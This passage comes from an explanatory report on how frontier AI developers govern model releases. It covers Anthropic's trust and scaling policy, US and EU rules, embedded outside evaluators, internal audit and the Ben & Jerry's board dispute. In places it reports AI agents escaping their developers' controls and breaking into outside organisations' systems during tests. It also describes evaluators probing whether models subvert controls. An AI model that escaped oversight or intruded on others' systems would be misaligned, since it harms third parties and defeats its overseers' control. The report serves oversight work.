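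This would make the trust the most powerful body in the company. Until then, it shares control with founders who have both a mission and a fortune at stake. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, and were worth about $141 billion at the listing price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge weakens personal greed as a motive, though a founder might still want a high share price for the charities' sake.

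The trust exists to check management, but its majority also allowed a manager to join a board committee that would otherwise have consisted of independent directors. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance.

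### Who signs off on a model

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the release decision to managers. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, staff tested a model against the capability thresholds and wrote a report. The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model needed stronger safeguards and whether Anthropic could release it. Before releasing it, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback from reviewers to the board and the trust.

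The trustees could therefore see the evidence before the public got the model. No independent body at Google is known to receive as much. But the trustees had no vote, so if they thought a model was dangerous, they could only advise the managers to wait, ask the directors to step in, or start replacing directors. The model could easily launch before they finished replacing them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

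The two people who signed off were also insiders. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He and Amodei are both members of Founder LLC, and at $83 a share, each held stock and options worth about $20 billion. They know the models extremely well and may be more worried about AI than most outsiders, but neither is independent of the business.

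Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Because the trust chose both, it has fairly direct access to the directors who follow safety and risk most closely. Neither man has a background in AI research, so they depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff show them. It would help if evaluators who disagreed with a report could talk to the committee without Amodei or Kaplan present.

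Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to a board member. Meta's planned channel would send every report to the executive who builds its models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for certain safety staff and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every three months.

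### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made an unusually strong promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. If a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic will no longer pause unilaterally if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

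The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. These give outsiders more information than before, but neither requires the company to stop.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Kaplan told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its rivals continued. The company's argument was that if the most careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer study the most capable models. It also argued that tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

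The argument about competition has some merit, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition intensified. Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

Under the previous version's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The rewrite took effect seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority, so they could not have outvoted the other directors. They and the trustees could still have objected in public, but none is known to have done so. They may have agreed with Kaplan or won changes in private.

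### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic did pause some work later that year. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured cybersecurity tests. On August 31 it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused, for several weeks, the higher-risk simulated tasks it uses to train models by trial and error. Anthropic presented both steps as the company's decisions, and neither the board nor the trust is known to have ordered them. Like OpenAI's pauses that summer, they followed a failure that had already affected other people.

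Thezvi concluded from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October that it would accept outside evaluators inside the company, as Amodei had proposed, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read its business plan as depending on AI that helps build better AI, and thought Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The company did warn investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which would make it harder for shareholders to claim they had been misled if a delay came later.

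On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would not bend to "business or political pressure". Taken literally, this promise is stricter than version 3.0 because it makes no exception for a close race. But it is only a chief executive's statement, and no shareholder or trustee could easily enforce it.

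Eleven days later, Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model. This went further than thezvi had expected, and Anthropic did it while thousands of employees could watch the share price. The delay is good evidence that Amodei will slow down when he thinks he should, but not that the trust could force him to.

### Has the trust ever refused anything?

Critics point out that the trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management, even when the company withdrew its best-known safety promise. Most of the directors it appointed are successful executives whom any large company would be pleased to have, so its choices do not show that it wants a different kind of company from the one the founders would have built. The founders can also probably change the trust's rules if employees agree.

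The trust's defenders reply that a body with the power to appoint directors should rarely need a public fight like the one OpenAI's board lost. Shareholders in ordinary companies seldom remove directors either, yet directors pay close attention to what large shareholders want. A manager who knows that the trust chose most of the board has a reason to raise a dangerous launch with the trustees early and to change the plan if they object.

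This is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell a trust that works quietly from one that always agrees with the company's leaders. Anthropic's record is not yet enough to show which kind it has, because in the known cases of restraint, such as the dispute with the Pentagon and the November delay, its leaders chose to hold back. A clearer test would come if Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees, after reading the evidence, removed a director who supported him.

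## What can outsiders add to an internal review?

Outsiders can make it harder for a chief executive to overrule a reviewer who has rejected a release, though they can rarely stop the release themselves. Regulators can fine a company that breaks its own safety rules, and outside evaluators can publish evidence that managers would rather keep private. Employees can report decisions that nobody else would have heard about. Most outsiders depend on the developer for information, and some need its permission to publish it.

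### Three state laws and a European code

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), except that Illinois also requires an outside audit. A developer can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the binding AI Act.

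| Rules | Internal governance | Whistleblowers | Outside audit | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework, describe the governance behind it, and comply with it | Anonymous channel; protection from retaliation | None | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar framework duty | No section of its own; general labour law applies | None | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
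| Illinois SB 315 | Similar framework duty | Confidential channel; protection from retaliation | Every year, by an independent third party | January 1, 2027 for whistleblowers; January 1, 2028 for framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Assign and fund responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks | No retaliation; yearly notice of the company's policy | No general audit; outside evaluators test models in most cases | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

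These rules give a reviewer a legal argument. Before SB 53 took effect, a chief executive who ignored the framework broke a company policy that he could probably have changed. Now he would also put the company in breach of state law.

The American fines are too small to change the business case. In the earlier illustration, the developer expected to lose $100 million by releasing the model and $300 million by delaying it. The expected fine would have to exceed $200 million to make waiting cheaper. Lawmakers considered a maximum fine of $10 million for SB 53 but cut it to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

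The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so a fine of 3% would be about $12 billion, and even a 2% chance of it would cost Alphabet $240 million in expectation. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also ask a developer to withdraw a model. It gained these powers only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily it will use them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole of the EU's code of practice, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

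Another weakness of SB 53 is that it mainly holds companies to promises they wrote themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A vague promise is harder to break than a specific one. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. The group could make this claim only because OpenAI had promised something outsiders could check.

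Illinois's annual audit should help clarify vague promises. To check Google's framework, for example, an auditor would almost certainly have to find out who serves as its "governance function". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit and framework duties don't begin until January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so an auditor cannot punish violations.

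### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Regulators can also use older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta is asking for penalties and an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

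California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also says the company obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI disputes the allegations, and no court has decided them yet.

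The prospect of a lawsuit can help a reviewer before anything goes wrong. If a reviewer refuses a launch in writing and the chief executive overrules them, an attorney general may later read both messages. Executives who know this may think harder before overruling a reviewer, but they may also encourage staff to put fewer doubts in writing, which would leave the next reviewer with less information.

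Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and the lawsuit gives its members a legal reason, in addition to their mission, to show that they use that power.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators cannot judge that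 monitoring or those procedures from the finished model alone.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to those systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text.

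Other evaluators get weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR probably had to bargain hard for its terms.

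According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR has no such authority, and Anthropic, which invited it in, could presumably ask it to leave. Removing METR after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, so the risk of bad publicity gives METR some protection.

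An earlier METR project, separate from the embedded team, suggests how useful this kind of access can be. In November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The researchers used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could give, but investors and the public still learned something that only the company could have measured before.

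A similar estimate would help Google's reviewers decide whether Gemini has reached the threshold for accelerating AI research.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, the day California sued the company. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's internal alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

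This is much more than OpenAI offered after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated that incident. They initially had only two days on site, and eventually had six. There was so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

But OpenAI is offering less than Altman promised. In many cases it approves each member of an evaluator's team and can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the article's conclusions warrant some caution, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz,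 who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the pilot and approved of the evaluators, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more detailed than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule keeps rumours out of the reports, and OpenAI would look bad if it declined too often. But an engineer who tells Apollo about a reckless decision cannot be sure that the public will learn of it.

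As far as is publicly known, no evaluator at either company can delay a release. If Apollo's reports come out after OpenAI releases the models they cover, a critical finding will mostly help with the next model.

### Access, fees and other business

An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has a reason to soften its criticism. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, but it accepts access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use. The access probably matters more to METR than a fee would, because METR could not do this work without it.

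Some evaluators have other business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially. It also names Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture helps companies adopt Claude under a partnership the two firms announced in December 2025. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but its consultants benefit when customers trust Claude. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role at OpenAI looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down.

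Listed companies faced a similar problem with their accounts. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned large consulting fees from it before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. The act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so managers could no longer choose who checked their figures. AI developers could adopt both rules voluntarily.

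Government testers do not need a developer's money, but they still need the developer to give them access. US testers also answer to an administration that has mostly wanted AI to advance faster, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### What Google signed at the White House

On September 29, 2026, Google promised to work with an outside auditor and to have a board committee oversee its safety controls. Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

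Each company agreed to four layers of control. Staff monitor models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks the same controls. The internal team and the outside reviewer both report to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems.

The committee would fill a large gap at Google. None of the review bodies Google has described would qualify, since even the AGI Futures Council includes senior managers. Alphabet could give the job to its existing audit and compliance committee, which consists of independent directors. That committee would hear about problems from people who do not work for Kavukcuoglu. But the accord does not call for it to approve releases, and Page and Brin would still have the votes to replace its members.

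The accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. Its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later make the measures law. Until they do, a company that said it followed the accord but didn't might face a claim that it had deceived the public, but a regulator could not fine it for breaking the accord itself.

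Anthropic and OpenAI have connected their evaluator programmes to the accord, and each has a board committee for safety. It is less clear what Google has done since it signed. Outside organisations tested Gemini 4 Argon before its release, but the accord calls for a broader check of whether the company's own controls and monitoring work.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Outsiders can also compare what developers promise. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria and explained each score. They adapted the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

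The companies did particularly badly on oversight. Only three had a board-level risk committee, and nine scored 10% or less for board oversight. Google DeepMind scored 10% for oversight beyond the board. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

Governance was also the area where the companies could improve most easily. The median score was 20%, but a company that matched the best of the 12 on every governance criterion would score 75%, the widest such gap among the four areas examined. A company can appoint a risk officer within a month or two, without waiting for the new science that better tests for loss of control may require.

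The researchers scored written commitments, so a developer with careful reviewers and a thin document would score badly. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than nuclear power or aviation, which have had decades of practice. A score can still help an employee asking for a stronger rule, because it shows that a competitor has already adopted one.

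The study predates version 3.1 of Google's framework, version 3.0 of Anthropic's and the 2026 frameworks from Microsoft, Meta and xAI, so the rankings may have changed. Meta now names the positions that approve a model, while xAI has removed its numerical thresholds. Google has added tracked thresholds but still names no board committee, so it would probably not score much better on board oversight. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change, which should make it harder to weaken commitments quietly.

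### Reporting channels and staff letters

Employees often learn of a bad decision in time to change it. SB 53 protects certain staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" they have information about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Directors see the reports from the anonymous channel every quarter, so a chief executive who overruled a reviewer could expect the board to hear about it if somebody complained. But the industry moves so quickly that the model might be on sale well before the directors read the complaint.

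SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on the Gemini app might not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, so it would probably not have protected staff at the partner that was testing Gemini for Google in May 2026 if they had reported its break-ins. Many DeepMind employees work in London, where they would have to rely on British whistleblowing law. It protects workers who report dangers to health or safety, but it does not require anyone to pass their reports to Alphabet's directors.

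SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to managers or the authorities, but not those who go to journalists. The California Legislature also exempted employees' reports to the state from its public records law. The exemption makes reporting safer, but the public may never learn what was reported. Much of what outsiders know about disputes at Google came from leaks, which SB 53 does little to protect.

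Staff can also pressure managers collectively. In July 2026, employees at AI developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei gave his essay almost the same title and made the pledge on outside evaluators. The letter may have encouraged him, but by then the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own security incidents had given him other reasons to act. Managers can also easily ignore a letter. In April, Google's managers signed the Pentagon agreement within hours of receiving one.

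A letter has more influence if the people who sign it are hard to replace and might leave. OpenAI's staff used that leverage in 2023 to reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman. But many employees own shares or options in the developer they work for, so a reviewer who delays a profitable launch cannot count on their support.

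## How can a developer inside a large company build a review that can stop a launch?

A developer that belongs to a larger company can give its review the power to stop a launch by requiring the reviewers' approval for every release and letting only the parent's board overrule them. Writing those rules is easier than stopping the parent from changing them, dismissing the reviewers or moving the model to another division, so the review also needs an outsider with legal rights against the parent.

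### Decide in advance what triggers a hold

The company should decide what triggers a temporary ban on release, or hold, before anyone tests the model. Once the results are in, everybody knows which launch a strict threshold would delay, and even honest managers start finding reasons why the test was too harsh. A trigger should be something an evaluator can check, such as a score above the threshold, a serious incident during testing, or a required test left unfinished.

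Scores are noisy, so the rule must also cover near misses. Suppose the threshold for cyber attacks is success on half of 50 test tasks, and a model completes 23 of them, or 46%. The standard error, which measures how much such a score varies by chance, is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the model's true success rate may well be above 50%.

Reruns make it more likely that a model will pass by chance. A model whose true success rate is right at the threshold has a roughly even chance of scoring below it, and so passing, on any one run. If the product team can ask for three runs and report only the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to 1 − (½)³, or about 88%. The company should therefore set the threshold somewhat below the dangerous level and count every run.

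The triggers should cover new public uses and major product changes as well as new models, or they would miss cases like Microsoft's test in India and the changes to Grok's instructions. Any list will leave something out, so the risk team should also be able to call a vote on an unlisted danger.

### Make release depend on a recorded approval

A developer can require the reviewers' signed approval for every release, so that a product team that sends them documents late delays its own launch. If reviewers instead had to object before a deadline, the team could avoid an objection by sending the documents late. Engineers can set up the release software so that nobody can publish a model without the approval.

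The record should name the people who approved the model, the exact version they approved, the evidence they read, and anyone who disagreed. Signing can still become routine, particularly for a manager who approves dozens of small releases a year. But the record lets someone check later whether the evidence supported the decision.

Meeting rules can also keep a panel from stopping a launch. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board may be unable to act if it needs too many votes or too many members present. They also describe the notice periods at Meta's Oversight Board, normally at least eight weeks for a meeting in person and two days for a remote one. A launch panel would need a notice period close to two days, because a model could be on sale before eight weeks had passed.

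### Separate the builders, the risk team and the auditors

Banks and many other companies divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could use it.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who manage its risks from day to day because they know it best. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise the builders and challenge their work. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two.

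For each launch, the product team would write the safety case and the risk team would try to find flaws in it. Internal audit would check that both had followed the rules. This would be a change at Meta and Google, where the executive who leads the laboratory also approves its models or oversees the organisation that approves them.

Schuett advises large technology companies to expand their existing risk teams, because setting up separate ones for AI could blur who is responsible. He wants a chief risk officer to be responsible for the whole process. The framework of G42, an Emirati developer, instead gives oversight to a board that includes a Chief Responsible AI Officer, a Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework only 25% for having an executive risk officer, because it describes several similar roles but not that one.

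Critics of the three lines say that risk staff often work so closely with profit-seeking colleagues that they adopt their attitudes. Risk staff may also lack the skills to challenge the builders, or see only what the builders choose to show them. Schuett quotes another complaint, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A chief risk officer with clear responsibility would help with that last problem, but an AI developer would still need risk staff who understand its models.

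There is little evidence that the arrangement works. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. It is widely used, and in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of it said their organisation followed it. But its popularity is weak evidence that it works, because regulators began to recommend it after the 2007–08 financial crisis and companies had reason to comply. The case for using it at an AI developer rests mainly on a common-sense worry about asking people to judge their own work.

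### What internal audit can and cannot do

The chief risk officer tells the directors how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. In his paper on internal audit, Schuett suggests that auditors interview engineers, read internal documents and attend the meetings where staff discuss test results. They could then find out whether staff take the safety framework seriously or treat it as a formality.

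Audits are too slow to decide whether a model launches. Developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, while most industries audit even high-risk areas only about once a year. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is too long for a model due out next month. So auditors should check the approval process regularly, between launches, and start a special review whenever someone releases a model without the required approval.

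The same paper distinguishes audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can overrule them. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and procedures but had not fixed known flaws in its software. An AI developer's auditors should read the policy that describes the release lock and also test whether the lock works.

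A developer inside a large company has an advantage over a start-up here because large technology companies already have internal audit departments that report to the board, although Schuett says these often neglect the risks that AI poses to society. The parent company could add AI specialists to its audit department and hire outside specialists for the most technical work. Staff auditors could handle the most sensitive material, and the outside specialists would make the findings more credible.

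Managers can still influence auditors informally. Few people know both auditing and AI, so the company will be tempted to recruit auditors from its own safety teams. That makes sense if the company waits a year or two before letting them audit work they helped design.

### Give the risk head a direct line to the parent's board

The chief risk officer should report to the risk committee of the parent's board as well as to the chief executive. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If every warning passes through the head of the laboratory, the directors may hear about a dispute only after the head has settled it.

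The risk officer needs the right to call the committee's chair the same day a dispute over a launch begins, and to speak to the directors without executives in the room. A regular slot at the board's quarterly meeting would not be enough, because a dispute can begin and end between meetings.

A direct line to the board helps only if the directors are willing to act on what they hear. At Alphabet, it would inform the board of a problem but would not make the board independent of Page and Brin.

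### Protect jobs, pay and budgets

The risk committee should control the chief risk officer's hiring, pay and dismissal. The officer's bonus should not depend on sales or launch dates. These rules make it safer for the officer to say no, but one who hopes to run a product division soon still has a reason to stay on good terms with the current division heads.

Outside members of a launch panel need slightly different protection. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members and that the panel choose their successors. They think a member should be removed only by a special majority and for a specific reason, such as breaking the panel's code of conduct, and never for how they voted. A panel that chooses its own members could become a group of friends, so members should also serve limited terms.

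Pay affects how much work a panel can do. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its former AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Meta's Oversight Board reportedly pays its members six-figure salaries. A launch panel that has to read hundreds of pages at short notice needs pay closer to Meta's. But a large salary gives members something to lose, so the company should fix it for the whole term.

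The risk team also needs a guaranteed amount of computing power. A promise may not be enough, judging by the complaint from the leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Internal audit could report to the board each quarter how much computing power the risk team requested and how much it received.

### Write down who can override a hold

Reviewers make mistakes, so somebody must be able to overrule them. The parent company's board should have that power rather than the chief executive, because the chief executive usually answers for the launch. The directors should vote and sign a written statement of their reasons, and the company should send copies to the panel, internal audit and any outside auditor.

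Schuett and colleagues suggest that the board should need the same majority to override a decision as the panel needed to make it. If three of the panel's five members must vote to hold a launch, a board of ten would need six votes to lift the hold. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, which shows that a binding review is possible.

Managers may try to avoid the vote. They could call a launch an experiment, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules should therefore define a release as any access by people outside the company, apart from a short list of named testers.

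### Make the rules slow to loosen

The company should be able to tighten its rules at once but loosen them only slowly. A looser rule might need the consent of the panel's outside members and take effect only after a year, and it should never apply to a model already in training. Managers could then correct a bad rule but could not rewrite it to save a particular launch.

If a test turns out to be useless, it could trigger pointless holds until the change takes effect. In that case, the panel could waive the test for a single model and record why.

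### How to bind the parent

The parent's board could abolish everything described so far at its next meeting. DeepMind's founders tried to prevent this with their proposed nine-member board, and Anthropic's founders tried to prevent it with the shares they gave to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A parent that already owns its developer can bind itself through a contract, a special share or money committed in advance.

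A contract needs another party who can sue to enforce it. Schuett and colleagues describe a panel that belongs to a separate organisation, such as a nonprofit, which signs an agreement with the developer. The organisation would be more independent than a committee of employees but would find it harder to learn what happens inside the company. They also doubt that many companies would agree to such a strong commitment.

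Even a binding contract may not stop a launch, because the usual remedy for breaking one is damages. If releasing a model on time is worth $140 million to a company, damages of $20 million will not deter it. The parties could agree on a much larger sum, but English and American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects. A court can order a company to wait, but it may take months to decide. The contract should therefore name an arbitrator who can rule within days.

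To use a special share, the parent would first have to put the laboratory and its models into a subsidiary, because a division has no shares of its own. The subsidiary's charter would then list actions that need the consent of whoever holds the special share, such as removing an outside panel member, changing the override rule or transferring a model to another part of the group. A court can treat an action that breaks the charter as invalid, whereas it often awards only damages for a breach of contract.

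A parent company can protect its reviewers' budget by committing the money in advance, though this doesn't give them the power to block a launch. Meta pays into its Oversight Board's trust several years ahead. The board's budget was about $20 million a year, roughly 0.01% of what Alphabet expects to spend in 2026, so a large parent that refuses to fund a panel this way probably has some reason other than the cost.

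### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield sold their ice cream company to Unilever in 2000 for a reported $326 million. They insisted on keeping an independent board to protect the company's social mission, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Unilever took charge of finance and operations.

The arrangement lasted two decades before it faced a serious test. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded the following June by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would keep supplying the territories. Ben & Jerry's board sued, and about seven weeks later a federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that the sale would cause irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December.

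The board could sue Unilever, but it could not stop the sale itself. It also had to argue over whether the decision was its to make, because selling a foreign business affects both a company's operations and its social mission. A launch panel would face the same argument if its founding agreement gave it authority over "safety" and the parent called a release a commercial matter. An agreement that listed the specific decisions the panel controls would be much harder to dispute.

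In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its political statements. Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake, according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. According to Magic Baltimore, Magnum had removed all the independent directors by January 1, 2026, leaving only the chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever. Magnum argued that the directors had become "ineligible", some for serving too long and others for alleged misconduct.

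The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which joined the lawsuit in March, said Magnum had also stopped funding it. Magnum said that it remained committed to funding the foundation's work and that its changes to the board followed the 2000 agreement.

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever, a ruling Ben & Jerry's board had waited 21 months for (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Ten days later, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported that three new independent directors had joined, with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. The board had five members by late October (Boursorama, *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer*).

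The new directors may prove just as stubborn as the old ones. The company told Food Processing (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New*, 2026) that it had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, but its owner may not have minded those. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that he worried about whether Ben & Jerry's would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with".

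In October the founders were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that any deal would need Magnum's approval and that Magnum says the brand is not for sale. Cohen said he could only try to put more public pressure on Magnum.

An AI developer could avoid some of these weaknesses. The parent should not have had the power to decide who was eligible to be a director, and perhaps an arbitrator should have settled disputes about it. The foundation's money should have been in a trust before the argument began. The board also needed a way to keep things as they were while a court considered the case, because an owner that has already completed a sale or replaced a board loses little by waiting for a ruling.

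### The Reuters founders share

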